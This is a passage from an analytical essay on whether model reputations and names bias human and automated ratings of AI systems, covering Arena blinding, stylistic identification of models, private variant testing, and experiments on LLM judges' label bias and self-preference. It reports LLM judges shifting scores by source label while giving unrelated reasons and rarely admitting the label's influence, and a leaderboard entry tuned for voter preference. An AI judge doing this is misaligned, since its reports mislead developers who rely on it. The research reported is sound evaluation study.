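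If similarity does decide the direction, each model could gain something like a reputation with a rater. Two answers in the same house style would seem alike, so a good first answer would raise the score of the second. An answer in a different style would seem unlike the first and be rated lower by comparison. Both effects would help the model that made the better first impression. This is a prediction from the theory, and the studies of athletes and exams don't test it.

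First impressions can also change the evidence a rater collects. In Haar's later experiments, people questioned virtual students and then graded them. They asked harder questions when they expected a student to do well, especially early in the exam. Someone testing chatbots also chooses the questions, and may give harder prompts to a model that starts well than to one that starts badly. Harder prompts may lead to more mistakes and easier ones may hide faults, so the ratings could understate the difference between the two models even if the tester rates each answer fairly.

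### What preference data for AI shows so far

The order in which annotators see items measurably affects some annotations used to train AI, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*. Two papers from 2026 deal with preference data for language models.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often annotators contradict themselves. In two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, they looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

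A reputation formed during the session could produce such changes if the annotator's opinion of the model changed between ratings, but so could contrast with the previous answer or inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues sort the repeated cases by type of content, and most fall into a category for responses with no real opinion behind them. They propose checking whether preferences change with the order of presentation, but their own experiments cover repeated and reworded items and don't test the influence of the preceding item.

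In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. That is why removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts aren't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

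The other paper, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), contains no data from raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to distressing material changes what annotators prefer. They suspect that annotators under strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The evidence for such strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that little is known about conditions in preference ranking.

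Using many raters might not cancel out the effect of earlier outputs. If a share f of the votes comes from raters affected by those outputs, and the effect raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall vote moves by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits those votes exactly would score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher, and further training could then make such answers more common.

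Shared working conditions would also make the size of the shift harder to estimate. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and opinions within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their votes carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. All three inputs are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

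Their main prediction about raters is that the taste for validating answers grows with exposure. Testing this requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold, so the planned pilot uses public models instead. It would compare three training stages of one open model on 200 prompts to check whether the measures of emotional style are reliable. Even a clear result wouldn't show that the raters' state had caused a difference between the stages.

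Neither paper isolates the effect of reputation. An annotator with no stable opinion may be inconsistent about every model, and a tired one may prefer comforting answers whichever model wrote them. To separate reputation from these effects, an analyst would need to know which system produced each output and the order in which each rater saw them. The analyst could then add the rater's last score for the same system to the regression, alongside the score for the previous item. If the last score for that system still predicted the next one after adjusting for output quality and the rater's leniency, the rater would probably be carrying an opinion of the system from one output to the next.

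## Whether hiding the names removes the reputation

In its battles, Arena counts only votes cast before the models' names appear, so raters can't use the names to apply an opinion formed from earlier answers. A model's reputation can affect these votes only through what the answers contain or how they arrive on the screen. If two models' answers were identical in both respects, raters would have no way to favour the more famous one.

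Hiding the names removes much of reputation's influence. Someone who has read that Google's latest model is the best in the world, but has never used it, cannot act on that belief in a battle. Many visitors are probably in this position with most of the models they compare. Arena's operators also discard conversations that name a model or company, as Chiang and colleagues described.

There is overwhelming evidence that software can tell which model wrote a response, but little evidence that ordinary raters can, and almost none on whether recognising a model changes their votes. People who doubt that blinding works often assume from the software results that raters can recognise models too, and that this changes how they vote.

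### How an identity can leak

Hiding a model's name fails most obviously when the model gives the name itself. *ARIA AI Red Team Challenge*, a tester's account of an exercise by the US standards agency NIST, describes three models hidden behind pseudonyms. The tester asked each one for its name and developer. Two answered at once, and the third answered after one more prompt. Singh and colleagues traced 64 out of 78 unreleased models on Arena to their makers by using the models' descriptions of themselves.

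Self-descriptions can also be wrong. In *What specific ai model are you?*, the AI company Opper asked twenty models what they were. Fourteen gave false answers, and many claimed to be a rival such as Claude or ChatGPT. A voter who believes such an answer judges the model by another model's reputation. Arena's keyword filter should catch both true and false names, but it could miss a hint, such as a remark about when the training data ends.

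Refusals may give a model away too, because regular users learn the stock sentence their usual assistant uses to decline requests. Most voters would probably mark down a refusal from any model, so any extra effect of the name would be hard to detect. If a site displays answers as the models produce them, a long pause before the first word is another possible clue. Nobody seems to have measured how often refusals or speed help voters identify the model correctly.

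Rumours also circulate about unreleased models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models. According to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, OpenAI's GPT-5 first appeared on the platform as "summit" and a Google image model as "Nano Banana". Users try to work out who is behind such a label. They see the label only after voting, so a rumour that "summit" is GPT-5 can't affect the vote directly. But it can make people look out for a new OpenAI model, and perhaps credit OpenAI with any answer that seems unusually good.

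### What software can recognise

Writing style is the most studied way that an answer can reveal which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models and tested it on answers not used in training. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The classifier remains accurate when answers have little formatting. In a separate test with four smaller models, it scored 96.3% on ordinary answers, 91.4% when the researchers told the models to avoid lists, bold type and other markup, and 93.0% when answers were limited to 100 words. Shuffling the words of an answer hardly lowered the accuracy, so much of the signal lies in which words a model uses. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after the answers were rewritten or translated. An arena that removed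 all formatting would therefore still leave most of the clues to a model's identity, at least for software.

Current language models can identify which model wrote a text without the thousands of examples the classifier learned from. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of the texts by eight other companies' models.

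It identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The models in the study usually named an older model from the same company, presumably because their training data contained little or nothing about the new one.

If people recognise answers in a similar way, a voter would know the maker but not that the model is new, and would judge it by its predecessors. Reputation could also go to the wrong company. The three best-performing models in the study attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think Moonshot may have trained the model on Claude's outputs. A voter who admires Claude and recognises it by its dry wit and spaced dashes might therefore favour Kimi K3 by mistake.

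### Whether people can do it

*M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few direct tests. After seeing five examples, postdocs and PhD students in language technology read texts from four possible sources, which in some cases included a human. They named the right source 21% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and the best group reached 27%. With only about 170 judgments, the margin of error is six or seven points, so the result is consistent with guessing and makes much real skill unlikely.

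Five examples is very little practice, and the models are now several generations old. Arena's regular users see two more labelled examples each time they vote. The people who built the 97% classifier had also spent much longer with the texts, and they did somewhat better. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, they could tell two models apart 60% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Their accuracy is probably a better guide to what an attentive regular can do, though they aren't typical raters.

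Results from related tasks also give little support to the idea that voters can identify models when the names are hidden. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 people couldn't reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news, for any of six models. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), twenty researchers in machine learning and related fields read titles and abstracts, ranked the possible authors, and put the true author first in 11% of cases. Both tasks differ from telling Claude from Gemini, which someone could conceivably do without being able to tell either model's writing from a journalist's.

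ModelGuessr's browser game *Which AI wrote this?* may provide better figures. Players match unnamed answers to GPT, Claude and Gemini and can tag the clues they used, such as hedging or lists. The site then tabulates which models people confuse. But players know the candidates in advance and are trying to identify them, while an arena voter may have dozens of models to consider and is there for help with a task, such as writing an email.

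The students in the *M4GT-Bench* test also guessed which OpenAI model wrote a text by how good it seemed, assuming that GPT-4 wrote best, ChatGPT next best and an older model worst. An arena voter who guesses this way and then gives the answer extra credit for that model's reputation would exaggerate the lead of whichever answer already looked better, regardless of which model wrote it.

### Whether a guess changes the vote

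A voter can recognise a model and still vote on the answer. To see how much recognition could matter, suppose that a share g of voters try to guess the models, and that they match the two answers to the right ones with probability a. They then lean by L, in log-odds, towards the answer they attribute to the model they admire. Right guesses help that model and wrong guesses hurt it, so if the two models are equally good, its net advantage is roughly

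g × (2a − 1) × L

The table uses the lean of 0.2 from the earlier example and converts the result to Elo points.

| Guesses that are right | Every voter guesses | A quarter of voters guess |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 10 | 3 |
| 98% | 33 | 8 |

The 65% row roughly matches what the Carnegie Mellon team achieved. If every voter guessed that well and acted on the guess, the effect would exceed the 7 points that separated first and second place in November. If only a quarter of voters did so, the effect would be less than half that gap. A sensible voter would also rely less on an uncertain guess, which would shrink the effect further.

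The table depends on L, which nobody has measured. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tested how model names affect automated judges but left people out of that test because "humans are not likely to be impacted by the anonymity of model names". That assumption is surprising, given how much trouble arenas take to hide the names.

Arena doesn't appear to have published a comparison of its battle votes with those from Side by Side, where users see the names. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because Side by Side users may choose the models for the kind of question they have in mind. If Claude did better with its name showing, that could be because people pick it for help with code.

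The nearest published comparison concerns human and AI authors. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between human and GPT-4 versions of a story in various styles, with the labels hidden, correct or swapped. For a version full of spoonerisms, 76% preferred GPT-4's text with the labels hidden, 53% with correct labels and 65% with swapped labels. A penalty for AI would explain the drop to 53%, but it should also have pushed the swapped figure above 76%, because GPT-4's text then had the human label. For a version that avoids a particular letter, the figures were 47%, 39% and 18%, so swapping the labels again lowered the preference for GPT-4's text when a penalty for AI should have raised it. Each percentage comes from about thirty people, so differences this large in a single style can easily arise by chance.

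*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that automated judges favour their own models' answers even when the names are hidden, so style alone can evidently attract a preference. It is not yet known whether style has the same effect on people and, if it does, whether they are responding to a reputation or just to a style they like.

### A skewed ranking without a biased voter

The private testing that Singh and colleagues criticise can skew a ranking even if no voter recognises a model. To show how, they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, on Arena in March 2025 without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

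Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. If a company enters several identical copies of a model and publishes only the best score, chance will tend to make that score too high. On average, the best of two copies will be about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 17 and the best of 27 about 22. Better blinding wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from the company's choice of which score to publish.

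Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Aya model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference. In their simulation, where variants differ in quality, private testing raises the best score by much more than luck alone would. However, the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

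In *Our response*, Arena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to nothing as new votes come in. That is believable for the part of the gain that comes from luck, since the calculation above gives about 14 points for fifty identical copies with 3,000 votes each. Arena also points out that the two scores for the small Aya model were well within each other's margin of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the researchers' criticism, because a company that can keep the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from that kind of noise.

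Arena is on stronger ground when it argues that finding the best variant is what a good benchmark is for. If a company releases the variant that voters liked most, its high score is partly deserved. It may still have an unfair advantage over a rival that tested only one. (Neither side is disinterested. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.)

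They also disagree about whether private testing was secret. Arena cites a policy on unreleased models that LMSYS published in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). But in its reply, Arena also promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the older text had left this unclear.

Arena states in its current policy that companies can enter multiple variants, as far as its capacity allows, and can withdraw one before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a limit, such as three variants at a time, and the policy does neither. On fresh votes, Arena went further than it had promised. In its reply, it planned to mark scores as provisional only when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, but it now marks the score of any model that it first tested under a codename.

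Fresh votes help only if the company releases the model it tested. In April 2025, the leaderboard listed an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025), the arena's operators said that this version was customised to optimise for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the version that anyone could download. Until then, readers of the leaderboard had been judging the downloadable version by votes on the experimental one.

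### Codenamed models as accidental blind trials

A codename limits the influence of reputation more than an ordinary blind vote does, because before release the public has not been able to read reviews of the model or get used to its style. A rise in an admired model's score after its release would therefore suggest that voters recognise it.

Selective publication pushes scores the other way. When a company releases its best-scoring variant, luck has probably inflated that variant's score, so the score should fall as new votes come in. The two effects could cancel out, so a stable score wouldn't rule out either. An analyst could avoid this problem by discarding the votes used to choose the variant and comparing only later pre-release votes with those from after the launch, but companies don't always leave a variant up long enough to collect those later votes.

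DeepSeek might be the most interesting case because the Chinese company tested prototypes on the site months before its R1 model drew attention in the West. There should be votes from when few people outside China had an opinion of the company. But the prototypes weren't R1, so a jump in the score could mean that R1 was better.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

The best-known public blind test grew out of a dispute over GPT-5. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025 and removed its older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were furious. They found GPT-4o warm and engaging and GPT-5 stiff, and some wanted the old model back.

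An anonymous developer then built a website where people could check whether they really preferred GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that visitors saw pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5 without its extended reasoning. They voted over several rounds and then learned which model they had mostly chosen, so someone who had condemned GPT-5 online could find out that they preferred its answers.

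For an individual, that is a useful check on whether the name influenced their preference, but it is much weaker as a poll. The visitors chose to come, many presumably because they already had strong feelings about one of the models, and people whose result surprised them had more reason to share it. Those most attached to GPT-4o were also the most likely to recognise it. Their complaint was about tone, which the site couldn't hide, so we can't tell from their votes whether they were loyal to the model or preferred how it wrote.

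To avoid relying on whoever volunteers, Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings, paid 490 vetted evaluators to hold 850 double-blind conversations with the models. The conversations took 750 hours in total, an average of more than 50 minutes each. Paid evaluators have less reason to promote a favourite. A long conversation is also a fairer test of whether a model is pleasant to talk to than a pair of short answers, but it gives the evaluator more time to recognise the model.

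The newsletter AI Blew My Mind drew broader conclusions from less evidence in *We Blind-Tested ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini* (2026), in which over 100 readers voted in each of eight rounds. Claude won four, Gemini three and ChatGPT one, even though ChatGPT is, according to the newsletter, the only one most people have heard of. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT's popularity rests on its name, because if all three models were equally likely to win each round, ChatGPT would win one or none of the eight about a fifth of the time. Having over 100 voters per round doesn't help much, because they all judged the same eight sets of answers. To measure the effect of the name, the newsletter would have had to show the same answers to a second group of readers with the names attached.

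## What happens when automated judges are told the source

It is awkward to show people the same answers with and without names, because someone who has already judged an answer can't judge it afresh under a second name. LLM judges avoid this problem because every rating can take place in a new conversation. Their ratings are also cheap. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) collected 10,944 ratings of four documents under six labels for about $36. The same design would have needed more than 2,700 people if each had rated every document once.

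Researchers increasingly use automated judges where human review would be too slow or too expensive, as Morabito and colleagues did when they had GPT-5 mark their participants' work. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, from a group at Stanford, OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks. If a model's name changes a judge's scores, the benchmark results will be biased, even if nobody involved has an opinion about the model.

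### Votes for a name

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then judged all thirty posts, picking the best one for each title and rating every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts with no model names, with the correct names, and with two sets of false names that each attributed every post to a rival model.

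The labels moved vote shares by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. The table shows the share of Claude's votes that went to its own posts.

| Name on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Claude | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54% |
| Gemini | 18% |

Votes can change much more than ratings when the posts are close in quality. If a judge rates one post 84 and another 82, a name that lowers the first post's rating by only three points switches the vote to the second. The exact percentages warrant some caution because Saraf and colleagues used only ten titles and report no margins of error.

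Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. A real name such as "Claude" may carry a reputation, but it also identifies the post as the Claude judge's own. Judges may favour their own models' work, which researchers call self-preference, so Claude's votes for posts labelled "Claude" could reflect either reputation or self-preference.

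Self-preference doesn't explain the Gemini judge's votes well, though. It gave Gemini's posts 45% of its votes when there were no names, 11% when they were labelled as Gemini's and 51% when they were labelled as Claude's. A judge that favoured itself would have done the opposite, so this looks more like an effect of reputation. The size of that effect can't be determined, because all three names appeared in every labelled vote. Whenever one post's name changed, the others' did too, and one post always carried the judge's own name.

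### "Your own" against "another language model"

Chae and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea, designed an experiment that removed model names and writing style from what the judges saw. They gave ten language models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as a character or an event, and asked each model to choose the 20 most useful. Each model did this 30 times. Nobody wrote a story, so the judges saw only selections of the same ready-made sentences.

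The same ten models then rated the unlabeled selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. For each judge, Chae and colleagues picked 40 pairs of selections with nearly equal ratings, one the judge's own and one from another model. The judge rated both again, this time with the label "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false.

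| Real source | Labelled "your own" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own model | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.4 points, while the real source made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own". Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of the others.

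Chae and colleagues found that the judges didn't favour their own selections in the unlabelled round, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The selections contained clues to their source, since simple software identified the right model for half of them, whereas guessing would get a tenth. The judges either didn't detect these clues or didn't act on them.

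The effect also appeared when the judges rated research proposals, but it was smaller, about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for overall quality. It reversed for feasibility, where proposals labelled "your own" scored about 0.1 points lower.

No model's name appeared, so reputation can't explain any of this. Being told that the work is its own can shift a judge's score even without a name, so a judge's reaction to its own name is a bad measure of that name's reputation. A better test would have a judge rate one output at a time under the names of two other companies.

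### Smaller effects in newer judges

Popov's experiment comes closer to that test because the judges rated one document at a time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rated four texts that Popov had written. Only the filename changed, for instance from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey". On a scale from 0 to 10, the GPT judge scored files with an AI model's name 0.09 points lower than files with a neutral name or Popov's own. Gemini scored them 0.20 lower, and Claude scored them 0.12 higher. The judges showed no consistent preference for their own maker's name.

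Popov points out that these effects are far smaller than the 12-point shift (out of 100) in the blog experiment. However, his figures are averages, while 12 points was the largest shift that Saraf and colleagues found. Popov's largest gaps between two labels on the same document were 0.39 points for GPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude, or about 4 to 9 points out of 100. Newer judges may be less sensitive to names, but the difference is smaller than Popov's comparison makes it appear. A filename is also easier to overlook than a sentence stating who wrote the text.

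The effect of the name differed greatly between documents, which the averages don't show. The Claude judge scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, and an extract from a popular book 0.56 points lower. The effect also depended on how the document reached the judge. In the main experiment, the exam answer scored about 0.7 points higher with Claude's name than with the neutral filename. In a small additional test, another Claude model passed the text to the judge. The name then made no difference when the text was part of the prompt, and lowered the score by about 0.3 when the judge opened the text as a file.

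The effect of the labels changed direction from one document to the next. This is hard to attribute to reputation, because a reputation for good work should help every document, or at least not harm some of them this much. Popov repeated every combination of judge, document and label 152 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but four documents are too few to show which kinds of text benefit from which names.

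### Preferences that don't need a name

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* deals with self-preference when the names are hidden. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. For each answer, the Stanford group calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

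If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the result is 2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model's result doesn't rise just because it writes better answers than other models.

The group repeated the rankings for 200 of the questions with the names showing. When the names were hidden, judges had placed their own models' answers to those questions 1.24 positions higher than outside judges did. Showing the names reduced this gap by 0.094 positions, to about 1.15, a statistically significant reduction of only 8%.

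So most of the preference must come from the answers themselves. Style, layout and habits of reasoning may contribute. The preference may also arise because a model uses the same medical knowledge to write an answer and to judge it. If it wrongly treats a drug as the best treatment, it will recommend the drug and then approve of the recommendation. The study can't separate these explanations, and the doctors' review that might show which judges were right was still incomplete.

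This seems to conflict with the KAIST result, where telling judges that an answer was "your own" raised scores. But a judge shown the name "gpt-5.6-sol" may not identify it as its own. When Opper asked twenty models what they were, fourteen answered incorrectly. The medical judges also saw the names of all eight models side by side, which may have pushed them toward scores that looked fair.

This measure can't detect reputation's influence on the judges, so it doesn't show that the influence is small. If seeing the name Claude Opus 5 made every judge, including Claude Opus 5 itself, move that model's answer up by one place, its average rank would improve by one both from outside judges and from itself. The difference between the two would stay the same, even though the name had changed the ranking. Comparing each model's average rank on the 200 questions with and without names would reveal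 such an effect. The Stanford group has the data for this, but the published comparison is about self-preference.

The preference ranged from 0.32 positions for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, out of a maximum of seven. A benchmark that uses a GPT judge could therefore favour GPT answers considerably, and hiding the names would do little to reduce this bias.

### Politics and nationality

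Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven judges score three models' answers to 58 questions, first without the models' names and then with them. They conclude that names make little difference on factual questions but a significant difference on politically sensitive topics.

The evidence for this is thin. The study's two main tables contain 36 comparisons between a judge and a model, with no correction for the number of tests. If names had no effect, about two of the 36 would still be expected to fall below the usual 5% threshold. Three did, and the smallest p-value, 0.0042, would not be significant after a standard correction for the 18 tests in its own table. The study also tested smaller groups of questions, some with only nine pairs of scores, which increased the chance of false positives. The direction of the effects is also uncertain. The formula subtracts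 the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive gap should mean that the name lowered the score, but the text describes positive gaps as increases.

A much larger experiment supports the general idea that source labels affect ratings on political topics. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 contested subjects, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with sources such as "a person from France" or the name of one of the models.

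All four models agreed less with a statement when told it came from a person from China. The drop was largest for the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6 points out of 100 across all subjects and 24 points on international politics. Three of the four models also agreed slightly less with a statement when told they had written it themselves, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found.

DeepSeek's ratings of a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence help explain these results. It rated the statement 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. With that label, the model rated whether the argument suited the speaker instead of rating the argument itself, which is different from expecting good or bad work from a source. On more ordinary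 tasks, a foreign name may matter little. In Popov's experiment, replacing "Sergey" with "Chen" in the filename lowered the average score by about 0.05 points with two judges and had no detectable effect with the third.

### Labels and the reasons judges give

Reading automated judges' explanations would miss most effects of source labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older models pairs of labelled texts, swapped the labels and counted how often the choice changed with them. The judges mentioned the labels in at most 2% of their explanations. They favoured "human" over "LLM" and "LLM" over "unknown". The "expert" label, which the researchers added for factual answers, had the strongest effect. For most judges, swapping "human" and "LLM" had a larger effect on stories than on factual answers. With GPT-4o, the swap changed the rate at which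 the judge picked a given answer by 16 percentage points for stories and 6 for factual answers.

They gave other reasons instead, and those reasons could change with the label. *The human-authorship halo* compares 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same judge discussed the same two texts, once with the right labels and once with the labels swapped. In about a third of the pairs, the judge switched its choice. For a story in Cockney dialect, Mistral Medium 3 dismissed GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang", but called the same version "more natural and less forced" when it was labeled as human-written. A developer who read only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the label had affected it.

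People may not notice such influences on their own judgments either, but these experiments collected no explanations from human raters to compare.

### People and machines under the same labels

Two experiments gave people and language models the same texts under the same labels, and they disagree about which are easier to sway.

In *The human-authorship halo*, 556 people and 13 models compared GPT-4's retellings of a story with a published human version. People chose GPT-4's text 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. The models chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time, a difference of 34.3 points. Every model was more sensitive to the labels than the average person.

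Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found the reverse. They showed 505 people comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each person saw all the comments under one label or with none. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the logic of the flawed comments at 3.35 when they were labelled as written by a human, 2.53 when labelled as written by an AI and 2.40 when unlabelled. The label made little difference for sound comments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their ratings did not differ significantly between labels after correction for multiple tests.

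The study designs may explain part of the disagreement. The literary study used choices between two texts, while the fallacy study used ratings. Choosing magnifies small differences, as in the blog experiment. People in the fallacy study also read 32 comments under the same label, so they could build trust in a supposed commenter, while the models saw each comment separately.

Labels may also have more influence when the work is hard to check. People find fallacies hard to spot, and even experts often disagree about them. Language models are weak at spelling. One of the literary exercises was to tell the story without the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The models chose this attempt 29% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% when it was labeled as human, and one model praised it for leaving out the letter. People, who can easily see the letter, showed no such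 leniency. Each of these percentages comes from fewer than forty judgments, but the pattern fits Bayes' rule, which gives noisy evidence less weight.

Neither experiment compared one AI company with another. The literary study came closest in a follow-up, where the models chose between a text "written by an award-winning AI" and one "written by a human". They preferred the human label about as strongly as before, so the award apparently did little to offset the penalty for AI. However, the award was invented, so the follow-up didn't test the effect of a reputation the models already knew.

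### What carries over to human raters

The Stanford group's measure would have the same problem with human raters. If every member of a panel admired the same company, comparing their ratings with one another wouldn't reveal the bias.

Neither the size nor the direction of these effects carries over to human raters. Both vary from one automated judge to another, and in the two comparisons with people, neither group was consistently more sensitive to the source. Human raters also have no obvious equivalent of the "your own" label, except when they work for the company whose model they are rating.

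These experiments are even less informative about whether human ratings lag. A judge that starts every rating in a new conversation can't gradually revise its estimate of a model's quality. Its associations with a company's name come from text written before its training ended, so they may be badly out of date when a new model appears. This lag would come from missing information rather than from giving new evidence too little weight. None of the experiments here tested whether judges underweight new evidence. Researchers could do so by putting a model's past scores in the prompt, followed by several much better answers, and comparing the judge's revised estimate with the Bayesian one.

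Results from automated judges are useful for planning human experiments. With these judges, the same source name helped one document and hurt another. If people behave at all similarly, an experiment that showed them a single answer under several company names could find a bonus, a penalty or no effect, depending on which answer the researchers picked.

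## Designs that limit the effect and tests that detect it

Nobody appears to have shown human raters the same AI answer under several company names, but economists have done almost exactly this with a scientific paper. The best evidence on what changes when judges can't see a name comes from peer review, but reviewers are experts who spend far longer on each paper than an arena visitor spends on an answer.

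### One paper under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who worked at the same institute. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's or neither. The paper had never been online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

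The cleanest comparison is between reviewers whose invitations gave no name, because the name then had no influence on who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The text was the same each time, so the label caused the difference, which was very large. But this result comes from a single paper, and few AI companies differ in reputation as much as a Nobel laureate and a beginner.

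Some of the effect may be justified, because a reviewer who can't check every step of an argument can reasonably trust an author with Smith's record a little more. But Smith's name raised ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could see the figures and tables for themselves, so the higher ratings on that question are harder to defend.

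In two further groups, the invitation named either Smith or Inoua. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review Smith's paper and 28.5% agreed to review Inoua's. Those who accepted Inoua's were more lenient than reviewers who had accepted an anonymous invitation, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Ratings of a little-known AI model could hide a penalty in the same way if the people willing to try it are also inclined to like it.

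### Smaller effects across many papers

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 real submissions to a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, one that could see authors' names and one that couldn't, and assigned each paper two reviewers from each group. They predicted whether a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance, using the blinded reviewers' average score as the measure of quality. At the same measured quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10.

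Average scores hardly differed between the two groups of reviewers, but seeing the names apparently led reviewers to score some authors higher and others lower, which would distort a ranking.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that this method can find a bias where none exists. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average is a poor measure of quality. If papers by famous authors really are half a standard deviation better, the regression attributes nearly half of that difference to fame, even if no reviewer cares about names. On the scale that Tomkins and colleagues used, this comes to about 0.3 standard deviations, or half of their estimate for famous authors. In some of the simulations by Stelmakh and colleagues, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them more than half the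 time.

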